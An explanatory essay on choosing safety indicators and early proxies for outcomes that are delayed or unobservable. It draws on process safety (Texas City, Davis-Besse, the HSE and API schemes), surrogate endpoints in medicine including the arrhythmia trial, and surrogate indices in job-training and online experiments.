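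The difference between activity and test results is easy to overlook. A company may test every alarm on time and still find that many are broken. Hopkins points out that all the examples of active monitoring in the Baker panel's report (2007) were measures of activity, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, and that the report never mentioned the share of equipment that failed when tested. In the hotel example, the staff's online course is a measure of activity, while the engineer who tries the fire doors is checking whether they work.

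Hopkins ranks failures in use highest because each one brings the plant closer to a major accident. He relies on the "Swiss cheese" model of the psychologist James Reason, in which an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. When a safeguard fails in use, a potential accident has passed through at least one layer. Activity measures, such as the number of people trained, are much further from the accident, and managers can improve them without making anyone safer. For example, a manager who has to train more people can shorten the course without doing anything dishonest.

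Failures in use are helpful only if there are enough of them to calculate a rate. Hopkins therefore recommends starting with the harmful event and moving back along the chain of causes only until events are frequent enough to count. At Texas City, explosions were too rare but leaks were frequent, so there was no need to go back further. At a small plant with only a few leaks a year, managers would have to look at test failures, or at overdue tests if test failures were also too rare.

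Under the same rule, an indicator can also be too far removed from the accidents themselves. Hopkins gives the example of Chinese coal mines, where by his account well over 10,000 miners were dying each year. Deaths that frequent can be counted directly, so no proxy is needed. If the mines carried out more safety audits but the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

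Some of the most valuable warnings can't serve as indicators. Before the Longford explosion, part of the plant became unusually cold, and managers should have treated this as a warning. But it was a single, odd event, and nobody could have decided in advance to count such events or calculated their rate. Hopkins wants companies to look for warnings like this and act on them, whether or not they help measure performance.

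Even frequent events need careful definitions. The Baker panel wanted BP to adopt a single index made up of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries. Its definition of a fire included soot inside a distillation tower, a burning vehicle parked beside a unit and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin. A broad definition counts more events, which makes the rate steadier, but some of those events, such as a shorted switch, may have little to do with explosions.

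### The dispute over "leading" and "lagging"

Most guides to safety indicators divide them into leading indicators, which are supposed to warn of trouble before it happens, and lagging indicators, which record it afterwards. Hopkins argues that the two most influential guides of the time, the Baker report and the British Health and Safety Executive's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), used these labels inconsistently.

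The Baker report sometimes used "lagging" only for measures of harm, but at other times applied it to leaks and alarm failures that had harmed nobody. It criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, yet the most important indicator it recommended, an index of fires, explosions, releases and injuries, was also lagging. In Hopkins's view, BP's injury rate was a poor guide because it measured personal safety, not because it was lagging.

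HSE classified indicators in three ways within one guide. It formally defined leading indicators as those that reveal failings during routine checks, and lagging indicators as those that reveal failings after an incident. Most of its examples followed a looser rule. Elsewhere it treated leading indicators as measures of inputs and lagging indicators as measures of outcomes. Hopkins's comparison shows how an indicator's label changes with the definition.

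| What is measured | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | Inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety activity done | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Failures found in testing | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Later guidance added further meanings of "leading". Kerin's *Lead Process Safety Metrics*, which describes work by a safety centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, counts a safeguard's failure as a leading measure if other safeguards prevented the consequences. If an alarm fails in use without causing an accident, HSE therefore counts the failure as lagging, whereas Kerin counts it as leading.

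In 2009, *Safety Science* published Hopkins's paper with more than 20 contributions to the debate, which Mazri (2024) summarises in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson kept the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about what it meant. Woods and Wreathall thought the field should discuss something more important, and Wreathall called his contribution "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!" In his reply, Hopkins sorted the definitions into two groups. Some writers, following HSE, defined the terms relative to a single safeguard. Others defined them relative to one central event, usually a leak, and called everything before it leading and everything after it lagging, but disagreed about exactly where to draw the line.

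Mazri adds a third group, for whom a leading indicator tracks changes in the organisation that could make it more or less vulnerable. For example, Reiman and Pietikäinen's *Leading indicators of system safety* (2011) divides leading indicators into "drive" indicators, which motivate people to do safety work, and "monitor" indicators, which show the practices, skills and motivation of the staff. Mazri argues that a better definition can't resolve these disagreements, because the label depends on how people use a measure. The same figure may be leading for one department and lagging for another. In economics, where the terms originated, a turning point is a change in the direction of a series of numbers, but safety researchers disagree about what counts as one.

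In the debate, Mearns asked a more practical question about whether anyone can relate leading indicators to lagging ones. A manager who spends money on improving training or inspections will want to know whether accidents become less likely as a result. Ten years later, *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed scientific and professional writing on the subject and found that nobody had demonstrated the connection. It also found little empirical research and concluded that most published indicators were not "solid" enough.

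This objection is more serious than the confusion over names, which an overseer can avoid by ignoring the labels and recording what each indicator measures. Calling an indicator "leading" implies that someone has shown it changes with the risk of an accident, which is misleading if nobody has.

### A pair of indicators for each safeguard

HSE's guide (HSG254) makes the question about causes easier to answer by taking one safeguard at a time. It tells companies to set a lagging and a leading indicator for each important "risk control system", meaning the arrangements for dealing with a particular risk or activity, such as maintenance or staff training. The lagging indicator shows whether the system achieved its purpose, and the leading indicator shows whether people are carrying out its essential parts.

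The guide has six steps. A company first puts someone in charge and involves its senior managers. It then decides which sites or plants to cover and works out what could go wrong there. In the third step, it lists its risk control systems and, for each one, writes down what success would look like and chooses a lagging indicator. In the fourth, it identifies the parts of each system that have to work and chooses leading indicators for them. In the fifth, it arranges for someone to collect and report the figures, and in the sixth, it reviews the results and the indicators.

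HSE works through these steps for a site that stores chemicals in 160 large tanks. Ships deliver most of the products to a jetty, pipelines carry them across a public road, and drivers load them into road tankers. Many of the products are highly flammable, toxic or corrosive. The main dangers are spills, fires and explosions, which could happen if equipment wears out, corrodes or is damaged, or if someone overfills a tank or leaves a valve open.

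Inspection and maintenance is one of the ten risk control systems at this site. Its purposes include preventing leaks from worn hoses, pumps, valves, pipes and tanks, and fires started by static electricity or faulty electrical equipment. HSE lists five possible lagging indicators and keeps only one, the number of unexpected leaks caused by equipment failure. It rejects fires caused by faulty electrical equipment because they should be very rare, and fires caused by static electricity because they should be rare and their cause is hard to establish. It rejects leaks from blocked tank vents because the chosen indicator already covers them. This reasoning matches Hopkins's rule, since leaks happen often enough to count and are closely enough related to fires to be relevant.

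HSE selects two leading indicators for the same system: the percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested, and the percentage of repairs completed on time. It rejects the percentage of inspections completed on schedule, which companies often use, because the test results are much closer to the intended outcome and nobody can produce them without doing the inspections. This is a good general argument for measuring results rather than activity.

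The example also shows the inconsistency that Hopkins criticises. For instruments and alarms, HSE's lagging indicator is the number that fail "either in use or during testing". HSE also says that a company could treat instruments and alarms as part of inspection and maintenance. An alarm that failed its test would then count towards a leading indicator in one part of the guide and a lagging indicator in another, though the company would learn that the alarm was broken either way.

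Each leading indicator has a tolerance, a level at which senior managers must be told of a problem. The management team must set it, not the person responsible for the work. For overdue repairs, the team might set a tolerance of zero or accept a small backlog. HSE expects someone to investigate every failure the lagging indicator records and to follow up whenever a leading indicator goes outside its tolerance.

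When the two kinds of indicator disagree, HSE recommends reconsidering the choice of indicators or the safeguard itself. If the leading indicators are on target but leaks continue, the safeguard is probably ineffective. If the leading indicators are poor but there are few leaks, the company is probably measuring something too far from the essential part of the safeguard. For instance, it may be counting general induction training rather than measuring competence at a particular task.

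The second of these conclusions requires caution, because a company that neglects its inspections may have had a lucky year. Still, pairing the indicators makes the claim about causes more specific. Mazri credits HSE with shortening the causal path between the two measures, because it is far easier to find out whether timely repairs prevent pump leaks than whether they prevent explosions. However, the pairs don't show how failures in different safeguards combine, and a major accident usually involves several such failures.

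### Four tiers

HSE's method lets each company choose its own indicators, so an overseer can't easily compare companies. After the Texas City explosion, both the Baker panel and the CSB asked for common measures across the industry. The American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 that sorts events and other measures into four tiers. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from an industry body called the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), explains the standard's 2016 revision.

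| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A death or an injury that keeps a worker off work; an official evacuation of the community; a fire costing the company at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A less serious recordable injury; a fire costing between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 3 | Near misses and challenges to safeguards | The process going outside its limits |
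| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Results of audits, management reviews and observations of work |

A release can also qualify for Tier 1 or Tier 2 by its size alone. The guide sets threshold quantities for flammable, combustible and toxic chemicals, and a release qualifies if more than the threshold escapes within any one hour. If nobody knows how long a leak lasted, the company must assume the whole amount escaped in one hour, so it can't simply claim that a large overnight spill was a slow one.

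The rules keep personal injuries separate. A worker's fall from a ladder beside a chemical reactor doesn't count, even if the injury is serious, unless a chemical release caused the fall. This makes it harder to repeat the mistake BP made with its injury rate.

Tiers 1 and 2 have precise thresholds, so an overseer can use them to compare companies or track the whole industry. Tiers 3 and 4 are less precise. CCPS says no defined line separates them, and whether a measure in either tier is leading or lagging depends on how mature the company's safety programme is.

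The tiers rank events by their consequences, which depend partly on luck. The same failed valve may cause a fire costing $90,000 on a calm day and $500,000 on a windy one. A leak that didn't ignite may rank below a small fire. An incident in which only the last safeguard worked may be a Tier 3 event, although it came much closer to an explosion than many Tier 2 spills. The tiers are useful for keeping consistent records, but an overseer can't assume that the risk of a catastrophe rises and falls with the number of events in any one tier.

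### Do minor events predict major ones?

Drawings of the four tiers usually show a triangle, with a few serious events at the top and many minor ones at the bottom. The idea goes back to 1929, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers have concluded that reducing the minor events will reduce the serious ones in proportion.

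Heinrich's ratio described 330 accidents of the same kind, but most readers have misapplied it to accidents of every kind added together. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who traces the confusion between personal and process safety to this misreading. If workers often slip on the same wet steps, most falls will cause bruises and a few will break bones. Drying the steps will prevent both kinds of injury, but it won't prevent an explosion. A plant with 90 slips and 10 gas leaks a year could halve its slips and report that minor events had fallen by 45 per cent, while its risk of an explosion stayed the same.

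Mazri adds that nobody has shown a fixed ratio between minor and major events in process safety. Major accidents in this field usually require several failures to combine, and a small difference in how they combine can greatly change the consequences.

Aviation provides an unusual chance to test whether non-fatal events can stand in for fatal accidents, because airlines are large and investigators record their accidents in detail. Barnett and Wang (2000) compared American airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal accidents and incidents did not have a higher passenger death rate. If anything, their rate was lower.

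There are several possible explanations. The airlines had few fatal crashes, so chance strongly affected their death rates. Airlines that take safety seriously may also report more incidents, which would make a high count a good sign. And many incidents, such as injuries during turbulence, have little in common with the causes of fatal crashes. The result shows that an overseer would have had no good reason to think that the airlines with the most incidents in total were the most dangerous, though it doesn't show that incidents are harmless.

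The evidence for using leaks is physical rather than statistical. A cloud of flammable vapour can't explode outside a refinery's pipes and vessels until the vapour has escaped from them, so preventing all leaks would prevent all explosions of this type. Preventing only some leaks will reduce the risk if some of those leaks could have led to an explosion, but not otherwise. No study cited here shows that refineries with more leaks have more explosions, and there may be too few explosions for anyone to find out.

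### Weighting each event

A simple way to allow for this is to weight each event by the chance that it would have become an accident. If a plant has several types of event, with n₁ events of the first type, n₂ of the second, and so on, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that one event of each type leads to an accident, then

expected number of accidents = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

A plain count of events works only if each event is about equally likely to cause an accident or the mix of events stays the same. Suppose a plant has 200 small leaks a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an explosion, and two large leaks, each with a 1 in 500 chance. The expected number of explosions is 0.002 + 0.004, or 0.006 a year. The next year there are 100 small leaks and four large ones. The total number of leaks has fallen from 202 to 104, but the expected number of explosions has risen by half, to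 0.009.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this approach since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Damage to a reactor's core is far too rare to count, so analysts review the events that power plants report, using a model of each plant's safeguards. They treat whatever failed in the real event as having failed, give the remaining safeguards their usual chances of failure, and calculate the probability of core damage, called the event's conditional core damage probability. For a hidden defect, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The programme counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

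For example, suppose a reactor loses its main supply of cooling water and has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if a maintenance error also disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, the chance is about 1 in 900. The same event then counts as about eleven times as serious.

The weights are therefore only as accurate as the model. Analysts can estimate how often a pump fails from records of many pumps, but they have much less evidence on how often one error disables several safeguards, or on how operators behave in an emergency. Because the model's assumptions are written down, other engineers can examine them and correct the weights when they learn more. An overseer who counts leaks without weighting them also assumes, usually without writing it down, that every leak is equally likely to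 lead to an accident.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Weighting can't help with an event that people haven't noticed. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid in it had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to protect the core.

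The NRC had introduced an oversight system two years earlier. Plants reported performance indicators, including unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety systems and leakage of cooling water, and the NRC gave each a colour from green to red. Davis-Besse's indicators were green while the lid corroded.

Most of these indicators had little to do with corrosion. A plant can run for years without an unplanned shutdown while acid dissolves its reactor lid, and a plant that rarely shuts down offers fewer opportunities to inspect the lid. Cooling-water leakage was a cause of the corrosion, but the limit on it was too high. The plant's licence allowed one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources, and a cracked nozzle can leak far less than that. Leakage from unknown sources did increase at Davis-Besse, but it stayed well below the limit. An indicator that compared leakage with the plant's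 own earlier level might have given a warning.

Another sign was that boric acid and rust kept clogging the radiation monitors in the reactor building, so staff had to replace the filters much more often than usual. Boric acid also built up repeatedly on the building's air coolers, and staff cleaned it off. Like the cold temperatures at Longford, these were unusual events that nobody had planned to count. Staff treated each as a maintenance problem and did not find its source.

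A precursor at another plant helped lead to the discovery. In 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found dangerous cracks in the same kind of nozzle, and the NRC had asked similar plants to inspect theirs. The event at one plant was informative about the other because both had the same component, which could fail in the same way.

The NRC later calculated that the damage at Davis-Besse had raised the chance of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000, which made it a significant precursor. The programme correctly identified the event as one of the most serious in decades, but only after the workers had found the hole, so the event had added nothing to the weighted total until then.

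### What makes a precursor relevant

An event is a relevant precursor if it shares a causal path with the accident, not merely because it is serious or frequent. An overseer can check this by asking which safeguards had already failed, which further failures would have turned the event into the accident, and whether removing the event's cause would also make the accident less likely. A leak of flammable vapour is a relevant precursor to an explosion, but a worker's fall from a ladder is not. An overdue inspection is relevant only if it would have found something that could cause a leak.

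A much clearer precursor had occurred at Davis-Besse in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood their instruments turned off the emergency supply of water. The reactor was running at low power and the operators soon recognised the problem, so the event did no serious harm. Eighteen months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators, again misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water. This time part of the core melted. A warning to other plants with the same design after the Davis-Besse event could have prevented the accident.

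The Texas City explosion also had close precursors among the refinery's many leaks. It happened after workers overfilled a tower while starting up a unit. Flammable liquid flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel that vented to the open air, and spilled out of its stack. The CSB found that a flare system, which burns off escaping hydrocarbons, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. The unit's blowdown system had already been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004.

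Those eight incidents were more relevant to the explosion than most of the 607 leaks in 2004, but eight in about ten years are too few to show a trend. The closer an event is to the accident, the rarer it usually is. An overseer therefore needs to track frequent events to follow the general condition of the plant, and also needs each rare event that comes close to the accident to be investigated separately. It is easy to count how many of these investigations take place, and BP had investigated three of the eight incidents.

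## How can an indicator be chosen when the outcome comes years later?

Many outcomes appear years after the decisions that cause them. A school authority deciding on class sizes, for example, would like to know whether smaller classes help children find better jobs as adults, but according to a World Bank blog post, researchers can typically report only a programme's effect on test scores. The authority can't wait thirty years to find out, and by then the results would describe teachers who have retired and methods the schools have abandoned. It has to judge smaller classes by something it can measure soon.

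The theory of early proxies is most developed in medicine, where they are called surrogate endpoints. For example, a trial of a cancer drug may measure whether tumours shrink, because it would take years to find out whether patients live longer. Like precursor events, surrogate endpoints are often more frequent than the outcome, so a trial that uses one can be smaller as well as shorter.

### Prentice's criterion

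Some medical researchers in the 1980s were willing to accept a surrogate endpoint if it was well enough correlated with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter rule, under which a test of whether a treatment affects the proxy must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. For this to hold, the proxy has to capture the treatment's whole effect. Once a doctor knows how the proxy has changed in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction of the outcome. In symbols,

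λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S is the history of the proxy up to that time, and x is the treatment. The left side is the death rate, say, among patients with a particular proxy history and a particular treatment. The right side is the death rate among all patients with that proxy history, whatever their treatment. The proxy must also help to predict the outcome, so λ(t | S) must differ from λ(t).

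Prentice applies the rule to breast cancer screening, where the outcome is death from the disease and the proposed proxy is a diagnosis of advanced cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without this diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. Otherwise screening could save lives among these women without changing the proxy. The definition also has to be narrow enough that women with advanced cancer are equally likely to die whether or not they attended screening. These requirements conflict, and there may be no definition that meets both.

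A proxy that meets the criterion for one treatment can fail it for another. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories could show whether an educational programme will prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent it.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a proxy would meet his criteria. In the large Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. He suggested that the benefits of such changes may take a long time to develop and may never fully make up for earlier damage. A later guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled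 trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Testing them requires data on the treatment, the proxy and the outcome together, which someone who needs an early proxy usually lacks.

### Why correlation is not enough

A proxy may be correlated with an outcome because both have the same cause. Suppose factories with more safety meetings have fewer cases of lung disease twenty years later, because good managers hold meetings and also install ventilation. If a regulator made every factory hold more meetings, the proxy would improve everywhere, but badly run factories would still lack ventilation.

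Even a proxy that causes the outcome can mislead if the intervention also affects the outcome in another way. For example, dust causes lung disease, but if a factory reduces its dust by switching to a process that uses a toxic solvent, the dust readings will improve while the workers' health gets worse. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause of the proxy and the outcome can also produce it, even when the intervention affects the outcome only through the proxy.

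The best-known medical example is the treatment of irregular heartbeats. People who have had a heart attack often have extra beats, which occur before the heart's main pumping chamber has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains why doctors treated them. Extra beats make the heart pump too little blood, and they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats should therefore have saved lives, and regulators had approved some based on this proxy.

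The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a summary of the trial's design, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly. Only patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which.

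The investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. In the final count, reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rates were 8.3 and 3.5 per cent, so the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

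If the investigators had counted only extra beats, they would have reported a success, since they had admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had reduced. The drugs were assigned at random, so it is very unlikely that the patients taking them were sicker to begin with. The drugs must have harmed patients in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture, though the investigators could not explain how.

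The trial doesn't show that suppressing extra beats is always harmful. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's later use, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. This fits Prentice's view that evidence for or against a proxy applies to particular treatments and patients.

### Combining several early measures

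If no single measure captures an intervention's whole effect, several together may come closer. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed a way to combine them that uses old records to estimate how well each early measure predicts the late outcome.

Suppose a pipeline company wants to know whether a new coating will reduce leaks over 20 years (the figures here are invented). It starts with records of old pipelines, which show the metal lost to corrosion and the coating defects per kilometre after two years, and the number of leaks over 20 years. A regression shows that, with the other measurement held constant, each 0.1 mm of metal lost predicts 2 more leaks per 100 km, and each extra defect per kilometre predicts 0.5 more.

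The company then puts the new coating on half of its new sections, chosen at random. After two years, those sections have lost 0.2 mm less metal than the others and have 2 fewer defects per kilometre. The predicted effect of the coating is therefore

(2 × 2) + (2 × 0.5) = 5 fewer leaks per 100 km over 20 years.

The surrogate index is the number of leaks that the regression predicts for each section. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average indexes. The old records don't need to include any pipeline with the new coating.

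The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The two groups must be alike apart from the intervention, or the analyst must be able to adjust for the differences. Random choice ensures this on average, but it would fail if the company had used the new coating only in dry soil.
- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the early measures together. It would fail if the coating also made the welds brittle. If brittle welds caused 7 extra leaks per 100 km, the coating would add 2 leaks overall, although the index predicted 5 fewer.
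- **Comparability.** The early measures must predict the outcome in the new cases as they did in the old ones. It would fail if the old pipelines carried dry gas and the new ones carry something more corrosive.

Athey and colleagues prove that analysts cannot test the assumptions with these two sets of data. No record includes the intervention, the early measures and the outcome together, because the old records lack the intervention and the new ones lack the outcome. They also show that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. An analyst has to argue from other knowledge that any effect bypassing the early measures is small.

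### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed their employment for 36 quarters (nine years). Over the whole period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

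Athey and colleagues tested whether the index could have shown this earlier. They set aside the late results from Riverside and took the old records from 13,725 people in three other places. They used these records to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over nine years, then applied the prediction to Riverside. The table compares the index with a simpler estimate that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

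| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters the index was close to the true effect, but the simple estimate was nearly twice as large because the programme's benefits later faded. This is a demanding test of comparability because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other places put more emphasis on training.

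However, the choice of six quarters depended on knowing the late results. An analyst who stopped after two quarters would have estimated 3.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2.7 to 3.9, which excludes the true effect. The interval was narrow because it allowed for chance but not for the assumptions being wrong. Athey and colleagues used the late results to check surrogacy and found that, with three or fewer quarters of data, knowing whether someone had been in the programme still helped to predict their later employment. The early measures had therefore missed part of the effect.

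A single programme in one state can't show that an index will work for other programmes, so they suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched late outcomes in several studies. If six quarters of data were enough for many job training programmes, an overseer could use the same index for the next one with some confidence.

### Learning from past experiments

Online companies have far more late outcomes to learn from. They test changes to their services by showing two versions to randomly chosen users, and the largest run more than 10,000 such experiments a year. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with results after two months at Netflix. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95 per cent of the time. A rule that never found any effect would have agreed about 79 per cent of the time, because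 that share of the two-month results was not significant. Of the changes that Netflix would have adopted on the basis of the index, 79 per cent also had a significant benefit after two months. The index found 65 per cent of all the changes that had a significant benefit after two months.

A company with many past experiments can also ask which proxy to use. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 experiments on a recommendation system to develop a measure of a proxy's quality:

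quality = r / √(1 + v/s)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome, v is the variance of the noise in the new experiment's measurement of the proxy, and s is the variance of the true effect on the proxy across experiments. A good proxy therefore has to move with the outcome and have low enough noise to be measured reliably.

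The best proxy depends on how much data the new experiment will produce. Suppose proxy A has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome but is noisy, with a v/s of 8, while proxy B has a correlation of 0.6 and a v/s of 0.44. The quality of A is 0.9/3 = 0.3 and that of B is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so B is better. With sixteen times as many users, the noise variance falls to a sixteenth, and A becomes better, with a quality of 0.73 compared with 0.59 for B. For the same reason, a single refinery such as Texas City may have to count leaks of all kinds, while a regulator with data from a hundred refineries might prefer to count only the incidents most closely related to explosions.

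Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies, giving each a weight. If two good proxies nearly always move together, the method doesn't give both a high weight, because their content isn't independent and the second adds little information. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends the approach to experiments large enough to measure the long-term outcome as well, though imprecisely. The more closely effects on the proxy have matched effects on the outcome in past experiments, the more weight the proxy gets.

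All of this assumes that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that an early benefit rarely turns into a late harm, but they gave examples where it had. Facebook removed some of its rules against low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

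Participants also warned that an index learned from one kind of change may be very misleading for another, and can go out of date even for the same kind. For example, a company might find that users who return after seven days usually stay for months, and then start sending everyone a notification every seven days. More users would return on the seventh day, but returning would no longer predict staying as it did before.

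The past experiments may also be a biased sample. Companies tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so they have less evidence on how well a proxy detects long-term harm than on how well it detects benefit. This gap matters more for a safety overseer, who mainly wants to detect harm.

### When there are no late outcomes to learn from

An overseer of a new technology may have no old records. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate index without at least some long-run experiments. Such an overseer therefore has to choose proxies by argument and make sure that someone can check them later.

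The overseer should write down the causal steps from the intervention to the outcome, as USAID advises, and also list every way the intervention could affect the outcome without changing the proxy. Prentice's criterion in effect requires this list to be empty, so the list is the part most worth giving to a critic. For the pipeline coating, a metallurgist might add brittle welds to the list before any pipe was laid.

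A plausible causal argument can be wrong, as the one about irregular heartbeats was. Philosophers of medicine often cite that trial to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* also describes a reply by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who argues that the case does not justify this preference and is an example of massive bias due to the drug industry's financial interests. Both views should make an overseer cautious about a causal argument from the company being judged. But before any late outcomes exist, there may be no statistical evidence to use instead. The overseer can still limit the damage from a mistake by using the proxy to decide what to investigate and not attaching large rewards to it.

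The list of other paths also shows which proxies to add. Athey and colleagues give the example of schooling, which may raise earnings through mathematical, language and social skills. A second mathematics test would make the estimate of mathematical skill more precise, but detecting an effect on social skills requires measuring them. The pipeline company should likewise inspect its welds for cracks instead of adding a second measure of corrosion. If corrosion improves while cracks increase, it shouldn't average the two into a single score, because that would hide the disagreement the second measure was meant to reveal.

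Later checks are possible only if someone starts keeping records now. The records should show which sites received the intervention and when, what the early measures were and how staff defined them, and how much activity took place. The definitions matter because the surrogate index works only if the old and new data measure the same things. Researchers could use GAIN as a test decades later because the state's unemployment insurance records let them follow the same people for nine years. The overseer should also write down the predicted outcome, so that nobody can later claim to have expected a different one.

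A comparison group makes these records much more informative. If a regulator first introduces a new safeguard at a randomly chosen half of the sites, it can later separate the safeguard's effect from changes that affected every site. Making the other sites wait is harder to justify when there is good reason to think the safeguard prevents deaths, but regulators often have to phase in new rules anyway.

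Finally, the overseer should set a date for reviewing the proxy when it first adopts it. In its guide, HSE tells companies to review their indicators, but when the outcome is delayed, an early review will find too few outcomes to test the proxy. Suppose a company has 1,000 km each of ordinary and coated pipeline, and the ordinary sections have 20 leaks per 100 km over 20 years, spread evenly. If the index is right, the company should expect about 20 leaks on the ordinary sections and 15 on the coated ones after two years, but chance would typically shift that difference of 5 by about 6. After ten years it should expect 100 and 75, and chance would typically shift the difference of 25 by about 13. Ten years is therefore about the earliest that the leaks could begin to confirm the prediction.

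The overseer should review the causal argument earlier, since engineers can look for brittle welds long before there are enough leaks to count. It should review the argument again whenever the intervention or the organisation changes substantially. Before each review, the overseer should decide which findings would make it drop the proxy, and between reviews it should keep monitoring for serious harm. The heart patients stopped taking encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months because a monitoring board was examining the deaths while the trial was still running.

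## What can be measured when the outcome cannot be observed?

An overseer can eventually check a proxy against a delayed outcome, but never against one that goes undetected or that a safeguard prevents.

People deliberately conceal some outcomes. Smugglers hide drugs in lorries, and a government that wanted a secret nuclear weapon would hide the plutonium it took from its power programme. People who hide things also react to the search, so if customs officers open more lorries, smugglers may switch to parcels. Other outcomes go unrecorded although nobody is hiding them. A nurse who finds the wrong drug on a trolley and puts it back may never record the near miss. Prevented outcomes also leave nothing to record, as when a burglar sees a police car and goes home.

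Better searches find more smuggling and better record-keeping captures more near misses, but neither can show how many burglaries a safeguard prevented. To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, an overseer has to compare places that have it with places that don't, or test whether it would stop an attempt.

### Judging the work or the result

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted government agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs and whether they can observe outcomes. Wilson uses "outputs" to mean the work that staff do from day to day, and "outcomes" to mean how the world changes because of that work.

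| | Managers can see the outcome | Managers can't see the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can see the work | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| Managers can't see the work | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a police force |

Generals in peacetime can watch every drill but can't find out whether the army would win a war. In wartime they can see who is winning but can't watch individual soldiers. Police sergeants can't watch their officers on patrol, and nobody can tell how much crime those officers prevent.

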